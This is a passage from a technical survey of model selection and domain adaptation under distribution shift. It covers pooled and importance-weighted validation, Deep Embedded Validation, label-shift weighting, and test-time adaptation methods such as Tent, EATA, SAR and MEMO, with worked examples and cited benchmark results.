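The rule gained 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine. It gained 0.44 points on Terra Incognita and lost 0.25 points on SVIRO. The overall average gives the two datasets equal weight; giving the 14 targets equal weight instead produces a loss of 0.05 points. Results on individual targets varied much more, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on one car.

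On all 14 targets, the rule, which was designed to maximise R, chose a candidate with a higher R than the pooled-validation winner, but on most targets this did not improve accuracy. The extra step accounted for 4,896 of the 7,584 models trained on source data.

This is evidence against one rule on two datasets. The interval is wide enough to include a useful gain, and random variation in training was large compared with the effect. When the same configuration was retrained with different random seeds, the median standard deviation in accuracy was 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. The networks were also small and trained briefly.

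Zaveri compared ten rules, including pooled validation, over all four datasets. None met the study's criteria for replacing pooled validation. Zaveri also chose the best rule on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, which on average lost 0.425 points compared with pooled validation. Past benchmarks with target labels were therefore a poor guide to which rule to use on a new one, although four datasets are too few to be sure.

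### Why a high correlation can still pick the wrong model

Researchers often judge a selection score by its rank correlation with target accuracy, which is 1 if the score ranks the candidates in the same order as target accuracy does and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On Zaveri's eight development targets, pooled validation had an average rank correlation over all 64 candidates of 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on OfficeHome.

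Most pairs in this correlation include at least one mediocre or bad candidate, but selection depends only on which candidate ranks first. Suppose a score orders the worst 48 of 64 candidates perfectly but reverses the best 16. Its rank correlation is still 0.97, yet it selects the sixteenth-best model.

A more direct measure is regret, the difference between the best target accuracy in the pool and the accuracy of the selected candidate. Zaveri's figures show that the two measures can disagree:

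| Source score | Average rank correlation | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Leave-one-domain-out average | 0.82 | 2.06 |
| Leave-one-domain-out average minus standard deviation | 0.75 | 1.16 |

The leave-one-domain-out average had a higher correlation than the version with the penalty, but nearly twice the regret. Pooled validation did best on both measures. The choice of settings mattered, since the best candidate was between 2.8 and 9.5 points better than the median one, depending on the target. Pooled validation avoided the poor settings and came within about a point of the best candidate on average. Part of that gap may be noise, because the candidate that measured best out of 64 was probably lucky in training.

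### Good checkpoints that source validation misses

The losses can be larger when a developer chooses among checkpoints of a single training run. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments on models that use a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs. In the cross-dataset setting, the target was a dataset with different users, phones and recording methods. In the cross-position setting, the target data came from the same users and phones, but with the phone on a different part of the body.

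Each run lasted 10,000 training steps and was checked every 100 steps. Source validation and the oracle each picked one checkpoint from the same run. Napoli and Borin varied three parts of the training method: the starting weights, the architecture and the training objective. The table shows the average gain over plain training, in points, for the ten best methods of each kind.

| Parts changed | Cross-dataset, source validation | Cross-dataset, oracle | Cross-position, source validation | Cross-position, oracle |
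|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 3.35 |
| Two | 2.53 | 3.53 | 2.14 | 6.48 |
| Three | 2.31 | 4.31 | 2.00 | 7.61 |

With all three parts changed, source validation recovered about 53% of the oracle's gain across datasets and 26% across positions. Adding the third change raised the oracle's gain but slightly reduced the gain under source validation. A developer who judged that change by the checkpoints source validation selected would conclude that it did not help.

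The oracle figures probably overestimate what a better selection rule could achieve. The oracle picks the best of 100 checkpoints using the same target data on which its results are reported, so some of its lead is luck. Still, source validation recovered less of the gain across body positions than across datasets. A classifier could tell positions apart more easily than datasets, which suggests that the cross-position shift was larger.

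### Equal source accuracy, different target accuracy

Source validation can rank a worse model first, and it can also fail to distinguish the candidates at all. In the Colored MNIST example, suppose colour predicted the label correctly in 75% of source images, the same as shape. A model that uses colour and a model that uses shape would then have the same source accuracy, but on a target where colour is right 10% of the time, the colour model would score 10% and the shape model 75%. A larger source validation set would not help choose between them, because their expected accuracies on the source would be equal.

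D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out source data but behave differently in use. They trained networks repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The networks had nearly the same source accuracy, so the validation results did not reveal how they differed on shifted data, such as photographs of retinas from a type of camera absent from the training set.

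Differences of this kind also occur within a single training run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, studied 540 runs on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, with 51 checkpoints each. In 391 of the runs, at least two checkpoints were within half a point of the best source accuracy. They chose among these near-ties by how well each checkpoint's predicted probabilities matched the source labels.

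On the 360 runs not used to develop the method, this improved the predicted probabilities on the target. Average target accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50. However, 76 of the full set of 540 runs lost at least a point of target accuracy, and one in twenty lost about three points or more, even though the new checkpoint was never more than half a point worse on the source.

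The second criterion, calibration error, works only as a tie-breaker. When Liu and colleagues dropped the accuracy requirement on OfficeHome and chose by calibration error alone, they selected the checkpoint from before training began in about 95% of runs. The selected models were right on only about 2% of target images. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy, and it is low for an untrained network that spreads its predictions over 65 classes because the network's confidence and accuracy are equally low.

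### When higher source accuracy means higher target accuracy

The best argument for source validation is that it often works when the candidates differ widely. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for many image classifiers. On new versions of standard photograph collections, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs, the points lay close to a straight line once the researchers had rescaled the axes. Models usually lost accuracy on the target, but the better models on the source were generally also the better ones on the target. (Pairs of models often show a similar line in how frequently they agree, which is the basis of one method for estimating accuracy without labels.)

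Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) made a stronger objection in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. On some real data, including Camelyon17, they found sets of models in which higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. They argued that earlier studies had missed this pattern because those studies compared models that were too similar.

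Both patterns can occur in the same dataset. With the 10% domain of Colored MNIST as the target, a network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both source and target, and an ideal shape model scores 75% on both. Comparing only these two models would show source and target accuracy rising together in a perfect line. But as a model shifts from using shape towards using colour, its accuracy rises to 85% on the source and falls to 10% on the target.

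Newer results suggest that the size of the shift matters too. Zaveri's correlations of 0.81 and 0.94 agree with Miller and colleagues for ordinary changes in image style and collection. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested models outside image classification in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. For a quantity such as the strength of concrete, their models predict a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. They tuned 12 methods on source data from seven engineering datasets and checked whether the improvement from tuning carried over to the target.

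Improvement on the source carried over to the target when both came from the same distribution, or under a soft shift, where the target covered the same conditions as the source in different proportions. Under a hard shift, such as concrete older than any in the training data or a new type of engine fault, improvements on the source and target were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04. For one family of methods, the setting chosen on source data changed the share of true values inside the predicted range by up to 47 points, sometimes for the worse. Reweighting the source validation data cannot help with the older concrete, because the source contains no concrete of that age to give more weight to.

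### Two examples from language

Zaveri's preliminary study included a language task, classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The data were 8,000 reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products, with each category in turn as the target. Zaveri compared pooled validation with a leave-one-domain-out score that equally weighted the average and lowest accuracy across the held-out categories. Zaveri used both rules to guide the same search over 100 combinations of settings and repeated the comparison ten times.

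Choosing models by pooled validation gave 83.07% on the targets, and choosing them by the more elaborate score gave 82.73%. The difference of 0.34 points is small, but its interval, from 0.05 to 0.65 points, excludes zero, and pooled validation did better in nine of the ten repetitions. The largest loss from using the more elaborate score was 1.1 points, on electronics.

A change of language can cause more trouble than a change of product. In cross-lingual transfer, developers take a model pretrained on text in many languages, train it further on labelled English examples, and use it in a language for which they have no labels. Standard practice was to choose the checkpoint by its accuracy on English validation data. *Don't Use English Dev* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) found that this accuracy was often unrelated to accuracy in the target language and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.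 Target accuracy also varied greatly between checkpoints of the same run, so two teams following the same procedure could publish very different results. The researchers recommended that papers also report the score of a checkpoint chosen with target-language labels.

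## Reweighting source validation data to resemble the target

Source validation averages a model's errors over source examples, so the kinds of input that are common in the source count most. If the target contains the same kinds of input in different proportions, a developer can correct the average by weighting each source example. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) proposed this for model selection. The method needs labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and it assumes covariate shift.

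### Deriving the weights

Write ℓ(x) for a model's average penalty on examples with input x. Under covariate shift, ℓ(x) is the same in both domains, because it depends only on the model's prediction and on p(y|x). The target risk is therefore

R_{p_t}(f) = Σ_x p_t(x) ℓ(x) = Σ_x p_s(x) · [p_t(x)/p_s(x)] · ℓ(x) = E_{p_s}[ w(x) L(y, f(x)) ],

where w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x) is the importance weight. The developer multiplies the penalty on each held-out source example by its weight and takes the average. This gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk if the weights are exact and the source covers every kind of target input.

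In the X-ray example with two models, 60% of source images and 84% of target images show the shadow. An image with the shadow gets a weight of 0.84/0.60 = 1.4, and an image without it gets 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. Among 1,000 source images, model f is right on 450 with the shadow and 350 without, so its estimated target accuracy is

(450 × 1.4 + 350 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 77%.

The same calculation gives 65% for g. Both figures are correct under covariate shift. Under label shift, the estimates are 11 points too low for f and 25 points too low for g, so the hospital would pick f even though g is better.

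### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Developers rarely know p_s(x) and p_t(x). They could estimate each density separately and divide, but density estimation is hard when inputs have many features. *Stratified Learning* (2021) lists several methods that estimate the ratio directly. A common one is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With n_s source and n_t target inputs in its training set, Bayes' rule gives

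w(x) = (n_s/n_t) · P(target | x) / P(source | x).

For example, if we pool 1,000 source and 1,000 target X-rays, 600 of the images with the shadow come from the source and 840 from the target. A good classifier therefore gives such an image a 58.3% chance of being from the target, and the ratio 58.3/41.7 is again 1.4. Training the classifier requires knowing which hospital each image came from, but not its disease label.

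Small errors in the classifier's probabilities change the largest weights the most. With equal sample sizes, a target probability of 98% gives a weight of 49, and a probability of 99% gives a weight of 99.

### How many examples the weighted average really uses

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

summed over the validation examples. It equals the number of examples when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single example takes over. In the X-ray example, 1,000 images have an effective size of 806, which is a modest loss.

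Now suppose that one of two kinds of input makes up 1% of the source but half of the target. Among 1,000 source examples, ten have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of about 0.5, so the effective sample size is about 40. If a model is right on 80% of each kind of input, the standard error of its estimated accuracy rises from about 1.3 percentage points to about 6, which is larger than the difference between many candidate models.

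The effective sample size falls quickly as more features shift. If an X-ray had 20 independent findings, each as common as the shadow and shifting by as much, 1,000 images would count for about 14. *Stratified Learning* also warns that the variance of weighted estimates may increase sharply with the number of features. Theory often avoids the problem by assumption. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or that its exact values are known. The ratio has no upper limit even when the source and target are bell curves of equal width with different centres.

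*Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) shows that the weighted estimate can also have a skewed distribution in small samples. In the example above, a validation set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare inputs, and the estimate then leaves out half of the target. If the set does contain some, each one the model gets wrong adds 50 percentage points to the estimated error.

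Developers can shrink the large weights and accept some bias. One way is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives plain source validation and 1 gives the full correction. With a power of one half, the effective sample size in the example rises from 40 to about 600, but the rare inputs get only 9% of the total weight instead of 50%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this trade-off for weighted training and notes that the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as the noise level. Developers often choose the power by importance-weighted cross-validation, but that uses the noisy weights again. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) covers another option, which replaces the denominator p_s(x) with a mixture of p_s(x) and p_t(x). If p_t(x) makes up one tenth of the mixture, no weight can exceed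 10.

Better ratio estimates would not necessarily help. One of the 12 methods that Lawal and colleagues tested on engineering data uses importance weights to set its prediction ranges, and gives no answer when the weight is concentrated on too few source examples. Under soft shift, it gave no answer in 76% of cases on the dataset with an effective sample size of 7, 54% on the one with 12, and at most 1% on those above 120. On six datasets, the researchers had created the shift themselves and knew the exact weights. There, the method gave no answer in 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones, so most of the missing answers were due to the small effective sample.

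### Inputs that the source lacks

Reweighting cannot account for target inputs that never occur in the source, such as concrete older than any in the training data. If half of the target consists of such inputs, the exact weights on the source examples average 0.5 instead of 1. A plain weighted average then leaves out the model's errors on the missing half. Dividing by the sum of the weights amounts to assuming that the model does as well on the missing half as on the rest.

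The effective sample size is not a reliable sign of this problem. For the concrete data, Lawal and colleagues report an effective sample size of 38 when the source and target ages overlapped and 60 when all the target concrete was older. In the second case, the method gave an answer for only 3% of cases, and its 95% ranges contained the true strength in 67% of those.

### Deep Embedded Validation

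Raw images from two domains seldom overlap in any useful sense, since a classifier can separate them almost perfectly. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore estimate the weights from each candidate's internal features instead of its inputs. Their method, Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), works like this:

1. Run the candidate on the source training images, source validation images and target images, and record its features.
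2. Train a small classifier to separate source training features from target features.
3. Use it to compute a weight for each source validation image, and multiply the model's penalty on that image by the weight.
4. Average the results and apply a correction that reduces the variance.

Adaptation methods that align source and target features bring the weights closer to 1. Kaichao You and colleagues bound the variance using a Rényi divergence between target and source. In one version, this divergence is the average squared weight, which equals the number of examples divided by the effective sample size.

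The correction in step 4 is a control variate. Exact weights average 1 over the source distribution. If they average 1.2 in a particular validation set, the set probably contains too many heavily weighted examples, and the estimated risk is probably too high. DEV computes

estimate = mean(wL) + η · (mean(w) − 1), with η = −Cov(wL, w) / Var(w).

With the best value of η, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between wL and w. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) had already applied a control variate to the weighted estimate and found that doing so led to better hyperparameters.

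You et al. used a different adaptation method for each task and chose its settings with each rule in turn. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Source validation | Weights from pretrained features | DEV | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA: rendered objects to photographs | 66.4 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Office-31: product images and photographs | 82.6 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
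| Digits from three collections | 85.2 | not tested | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| Office-31, some classes missing from the target | 87.2 | 89.4 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

DEV came within half a point of the oracle on every task. On VisDA, it scored 70.2% without the control variate, while ordinary importance weighting did almost 12 points worse than source validation. You et al. attribute that gap to unstable weights, because rendered objects and photographs are far apart in the pretrained features. Importance weighting also did 3.3 points worse than source validation when the target was webcam photographs and the source was similar pictures from a better camera. In that case, source validation already matched the setting with the second-best reported accuracy.

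### Whether covariate shift survives alignment

You and colleagues state that the estimate remains unbiased when the weights come from features. That requires the probability of each label given the *features* to be the same in both domains, and covariate shift on the inputs does not guarantee it. Write z for the features that a network computes from x. Then

p(y|z) = Σ_x p(x|z) p(y|x).

Even if p(y|x) stays fixed, p(y|z) can change when several inputs share the same features and the mix of those inputs differs between domains.

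Model g in the X-ray example shows the problem. It predicts pneumonia for everyone, so it can have the same features for every image. The source and target features are then identical, and every weight is 1. DEV therefore estimates g's target accuracy as 50%, which is its source accuracy, although its true target accuracy under covariate shift is 65%. For f, whose features record the shadow, DEV's estimate of 77% is correct.

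The error therefore depends on how much information each candidate has discarded, which is a problem for a method that ranks candidates. If alignment is complete, DEV is the same as source validation and would miss the failure in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample to feature matching. DEV is safe if the features keep everything about the input that affects the label, but checking this on the target requires labels.

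### SIMSHIFT: a test on engineering simulations

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tested these estimators on neural surrogates, networks trained to imitate slow physical simulations. The four tasks were hot rolling of metal, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. A simulation's inputs fully determine its output, so covariate shift holds by construction. However, the source and target have separate ranges for an important input, so the source does not cover the target.

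The researchers combined several network architectures with four adaptation algorithms that align features. They tried seven alignment strengths and four random seeds, for 1,508 training runs including unadapted models. Each selection rule was then used to choose the alignment strength. For three of the tasks, the table gives the normalised target error averaged over all combinations of architecture and algorithm. Lower is better, and an error of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of the source data.

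| Selection rule | Hot rolling | Electric motor | Heatsink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| DEV | 1.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Oracle | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Importance weighting beat source validation on hot rolling and heatsinks and lost slightly on motors. DEV never beat source validation by a visible margin, and on hot rolling its error was more than three times the oracle's, although its results on images had been near-perfect. It may have done badly on hot rolling because strong alignment made the features overlap by discarding information about how far the metal had been rolled. These results are averages, and some selected models failed badly with one seed but worked with another.

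Setinek and colleagues report that no adaptation algorithm or selection rule was consistently best. The best label-free combination used source validation for six of the 13 pairs of task and architecture, importance weighting for four and DEV for three. They identified these combinations from target errors, which a developer without target labels could not measure.

They also report that the best adapted models had lower normalised errors than unadapted ones on every task, but the two sets of averages do not appear to be on the same scale. On the motor task, an unadapted and an adapted network have almost identical errors in stress and strain, yet their normalised averages are 0.308 and 0.247. Errors in physical units are therefore safer to compare. For plastic strain, the main quantity of interest in hot rolling, the average target error was 0.020 without adaptation, 0.017 with oracle selection,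 0.023 with importance weighting, 0.031 with source validation and 0.056 with DEV. On this measure, adaptation could reduce the error slightly, but models chosen by any of the three label-free rules had higher average errors than unadapted models.

### Weights for label shift

Under label shift, the weights belong to classes instead of inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate them from a classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for examples of each true class. Let C_ij be the share of source examples that belong to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. Let μ_i be the share of target examples that it assigns to class i. If only the class frequencies have changed, then

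Σ_j C_ij w_j = μ_i, where w_j = p_t(y = j) / p_s(y = j).

The developer solves these equations for w_j and gives every source validation example the weight for its class. In the X-ray example, model f's predictions give weights of 1.8 for pneumonia and 0.2 for healthy patients. These weights give the correct accuracies under label shift, 88% for f and 90% for g.

The equations have a unique solution only if the classifier's predictions distinguish the classes. Model g's predictions cannot be used to calculate the weights, because g predicts pneumonia equally often for sick and healthy patients. A weak classifier makes the solution unstable. With two classes, any error in the measured share of positive predictions is multiplied by 1/(TPR − FPR), which is 1.7 for f and would be 10 for a classifier that flagged 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones.

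## How models adapt to unlabelled data

Adaptation changes the model itself, or in a few cases only its outputs, whereas importance weights correct how a developer averages the model's errors. Most adaptation methods learn from the model's own predictions, and all of them have some settings that the developer has to choose.

### Aligning source and target features

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and Lempitsky proposed in 2015, is the best-known method of unsupervised domain adaptation. The network has a feature extractor, a label classifier and a domain classifier, which guesses from the features whether an input came from the source or the target. Each training step goes like this:

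1. The network computes features for a batch of source inputs and a batch of target inputs.
2. The label classifier learns from the source labels.
3. The domain classifier learns to separate source features from target features.
4. The feature extractor changes so that the label classifier does better and the domain classifier does worse.

The feature extractor therefore minimises

L_label − λ L_domain,

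where L_label and L_domain are the losses of the two classifiers and λ is a trade-off weight. With λ = 0, this is ordinary source training. With a very large λ, the extractor can fool the domain classifier by discarding information, including information about the label. After training, the developer removes the domain classifier and uses the network without further changes. The main settings are λ, the learning rate and the length of training.

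Alignment can do harm under label shift. In the earlier X-ray example, half of the source patients have pneumonia, and under label shift 90% of the target patients do. If alignment gives the features exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier built on them flags the same share of patients in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source then flags half of the target patients, so it is wrong about at least 40% of all target patients.

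### Self-training on pseudo-labels

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for source-free adaptation. A teacher, which starts as the source model, predicts a class for every target image. A student, usually a copy of the teacher, trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct. After each pass through the data, the student becomes the new teacher and the process repeats.

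Developers often keep only the pseudo-labels to which the teacher assigns a probability above some threshold. A high threshold removes many wrong labels, but it also removes data, and the remaining images are mostly ones the model already handles well. With soft pseudo-labels, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for all classes instead of only its top class, and a threshold is usually unnecessary.

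Some pseudo-labels will be wrong whatever the threshold, so Rusak and colleagues also replaced the standard loss, −log p, with one that tolerates label errors better:

ℓ = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1,

where p is the probability that the student gives to the pseudo-label. Compared with the standard loss, this multiplies each image's influence on the student by p^q. If q is 0.8, an image whose pseudo-label gets 90% from the student keeps 92% of its usual influence, and one whose pseudo-label gets 10% keeps only 16%. The drawback is that the student also learns less from the images where the teacher is right and the student is wrong.

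### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

The simplest test-time method needs no training at all. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel, meaning each of the network's internal measurements. For a channel value x, the layer outputs

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. Normally μ and σ come from the source data and stay fixed. The method replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current target batch.

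For instance, suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear images, and fog changes them to 6 and 1. An image that would have produced a value of 14 in clear weather now produces 8. Normalising with the source (clear-image) statistics gives (8 − 10)/2 = −1, but using the fog statistics gives (8 − 6)/1 = 2, the same as in clear weather.

The method assumes that the batch is a fair sample of the target. If a batch contains only one class, subtracting the batch mean also removes much of what distinguishes that class from the others. Small batches give noisy estimates, and a batch that mixes fog with snow gives statistics that suit neither. One remedy is to blend the two sets of statistics. Maharana and colleagues describe a version that uses

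μ = (N₀ μ_s + n μ_t)/(N₀ + n),

where μ_s and μ_t are the source and target means, n is the number of target images and N₀ is a setting. With N₀ = 16, a batch of 64 images gives the target mean 80% of the weight, and a single image gives it 6%.

### Tent

Tent, short for test entropy, adds training to this step. Entropy is highest when a model gives every class the same probability and zero when it gives one class 100%:

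H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. For each batch, Tent recomputes μ and σ, outputs its predictions, and then makes a small change to γ and β that lowers the average entropy of those predictions:

γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β,

where η is the learning rate. The new values take effect from the next batch, so each image needs only one extra backward pass. The γ and β values make up less than 1% of a typical network's parameters.

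Wang and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, which contains small photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. At the highest severity, the unadapted model got 40.8% of images wrong. Recomputing the normalization statistics alone cut this to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from recomputing the statistics. Tent did not help with the natural, harder-to-describe shift in new photographs collected in the same way as the original benchmarks.

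The choice of which parameters to update is also a setting. In one comparison, updating all of the network's parameters never improved on the unadapted model, but updating every layer except the final classifier lowered the error from 45.6% to 39.6% on VisDA, where the shift is from rendered objects to photographs.

### What lower entropy does and does not measure

Suppose an update changes a prediction over two classes from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1). The entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whether or not the favoured class is correct. The usual supervised loss, −log of the probability given to the correct class, falls from 0.51 to 0.11 if the favoured class is correct but rises from 0.92 to 2.30 if it is wrong. Because the rise is larger than the fall, the change lowers the average supervised loss only if such predictions are correct more than about 77%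 of the time.

The update does not affect whether this prediction is correct, because the model still favours the same class. However, all inputs share the same parameters, so an update that makes one prediction more confident can change the predicted class of another input, and so change the model's accuracy.

Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, explain when minimising entropy is likely to help. It pushes the decision boundary away from dense clusters of inputs and into the gaps between them. This reduces errors if each cluster consists mainly of one class and the model already classifies most of the cluster correctly, because the few inputs on the wrong side of the boundary then end up on the same side as the rest of their cluster. Minimising entropy from random parameters would also place the boundary in the gaps, but nothing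 would match each cluster to the right class.

The digit experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. A model trained on photographs of house numbers had an error of 18.2% on handwritten digits, and Tent reduced it to 10.0%. A model trained on handwritten digits got 71.3% of house numbers wrong, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. A method that trained on source and target data together reduced the error to 38.7%, so the target inputs contained useful information, but Tent could not extract it from predictions that were mostly wrong. On corrupted photographs, entropy and supervised loss usually fell together, though their changes had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

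### How a model collapses

A model can trivially reduce its entropy to zero by giving every input the same answer with full confidence. Wang and colleagues expected that training on batches with shared parameters would prevent this collapse, but it only makes collapse less likely.

An invented example shows how collapse can start even when every prediction is right. A model gives each input a score s and assigns class A a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). A batch contains six A inputs with a score of 1 and four B inputs with a score of −1, so all ten predictions are right, each with 73% confidence. Suppose adaptation can change only one number, b, which the model adds to every score.

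Each input pushes b towards the class that the model currently predicts for it. At first, all the inputs push equally hard, so b rises because six A inputs push it up and only four B inputs push it down. When b reaches 0.5, the A scores are 1.5 and the B scores are −0.5, and the net upward push has more than doubled. Once b passes 1, the model labels the B inputs as A, so they push b up too. Entropy keeps falling towards zero, while accuracy drops from 100% to 60%.

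Multiplying every score by a large number would also bring the entropy close to zero while keeping all ten predictions right. Entropy alone does not favour this solution, so which solution the model reaches depends on which parameters can change, the mix of classes in the batch and the learning rate.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) recorded the process in a real network in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. They ran Tent on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs from 1,000 classes. Under moderate noise, the gradients (the signals that determine each update) stayed steady and the model worked well. Under severe noise, the gradients rose sharply and then fell almost to zero, and the model began predicting the same class for nearly every image. In the invented example, the push on b also fades once all predictions are confident, so further updates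 do not undo the damage.

In the follow-up paper *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the network's internal features during collapse. They measured redundancy, which is high when many features carry the same information, and a quantity they call inequity. To compute inequity, they averaged the features of a batch, classified the average, and subtracted the entropy of that prediction from the maximum possible entropy. A model that treats the classes evenly should be unsure about the average, so high inequity indicates a bias towards some class. Under severe noise, inequity grew quickly early in adaptation, and redundancy jumped as the model collapsed. Both stayed stable when adaptation worked.

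### Keeping predictions varied

One protection against collapse is to require variety across the batch. SHOT, a source-free method from 2020, makes each prediction confident but also keeps the average prediction spread over the classes. It raises

H(average prediction) − average H(prediction),

which is an estimate of the mutual information between inputs and predicted classes. In the invented example, the collapsed model scores 0 on this measure, and the confident model with ten right answers scores 0.673. However, a model that wrongly moved one A input to class B would score 0.693, because the measure is highest when all classes are equally common. The protection therefore causes errors of its own when the target classes are unbalanced.

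Niu, Chen and colleagues penalise redundancy and inequity instead. They compute both penalties from a running average of the features for each predicted class. This works even when inputs arrive one at a time. The averages still depend on pseudo-labels, so they can be wrong for classes that the model confuses.

### EATA and SAR: filters, limits and resets

Uncertain predictions are more often wrong and can produce large, erratic updates. EATA, a 2022 method that builds on Tent, therefore skips every input whose prediction entropy is above a threshold, usually 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, this is about 2.76 nats, the entropy of a prediction spread evenly over 16 classes, so the filter still lets through many uncertain predictions. According to Liang and colleagues, EATA also avoids redundant inputs.

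To limit drift, EATA penalises moving parameters away from their source values, especially the parameters that matter most to the source task. Estimating this importance requires about 2,000 images that resemble the source data, which a hospital with only the finished model may not have.

SAR, which Niu, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same entropy filter without the source images. It also looks for parameters at which small changes do not raise the entropy much, by solving

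min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} H(θ + ε),

where θ stands for the adaptable parameters and ε for a disturbance of size at most ρ. In practice, SAR takes a small step in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. The aim is to make one bad update do less damage. Finally, SAR tracks a running average of the entropy and restores the source parameters if it falls below a set limit, since a collapsed model has abnormally low entropy.

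The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the most severe version of ImageNet-C when images arrive sorted by class. MEMO, in the last column, resets the model after every image.

| Network and normalisation | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | SAR | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | not tested | 24.0 |
| ResNet-50, group | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 | 31.3 |
| Vision transformer, layer | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 39.1 |

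Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics separately for each image, so the other images in the batch do not affect them. Tent and EATA both failed badly on the network with batch normalisation when the images were sorted by class, which is a harsh test.

Each part of SAR contributed to its result on the vision transformer. In separate runs, plain entropy minimisation scored 47.6%, the filter raised this to 53.1%, the search for flat regions to 54.5% and the reset to 58.2%. The reset mattered for only two corruptions, snow and frost, raising accuracy from about 20% to almost 50%. A reset limits the damage but also discards what the model had learned. In the 2025 experiments, the feature penalties made resets unnecessary. On a long stream with unbalanced classes, they also raised the accuracy of a network with group normalisation by up to 21.9 points over SAR.

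### Adapting to one input at a time

A method can avoid drift altogether by starting afresh for each input. MEMO does this in four steps:

1. Make several altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Average the model's predictions over the copies.
3. Update the model to lower the entropy of the average.
4. Predict the class of the original image, then restore the source parameters.

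Averaging the predictions before minimising the entropy pushes the model to make similar predictions for all the altered copies. If the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one copy and (0.1, 0.9) for another, each prediction is confident, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has the highest entropy. The method assumes that the alterations leave the class unchanged. The developer has to choose the alterations, their number and the learning rate.

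Batch size, class order and mixed corruptions don't affect MEMO, because no image influences the next. For the same reason, it can't accumulate information about the target data. It is also slow. Niu, Wu and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with about 2 milliseconds for Tent.

Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces entropy with a task that has known answers. During source training, the network learns both to classify images and to identify which rotation a program has applied to them, using the same early layers for both tasks. At test time, the program rotates each new image and trains the shared layers to identify the rotation. The network then classifies the image with the updated layers. The rotation task needs no human labels, because the program chooses each rotation.

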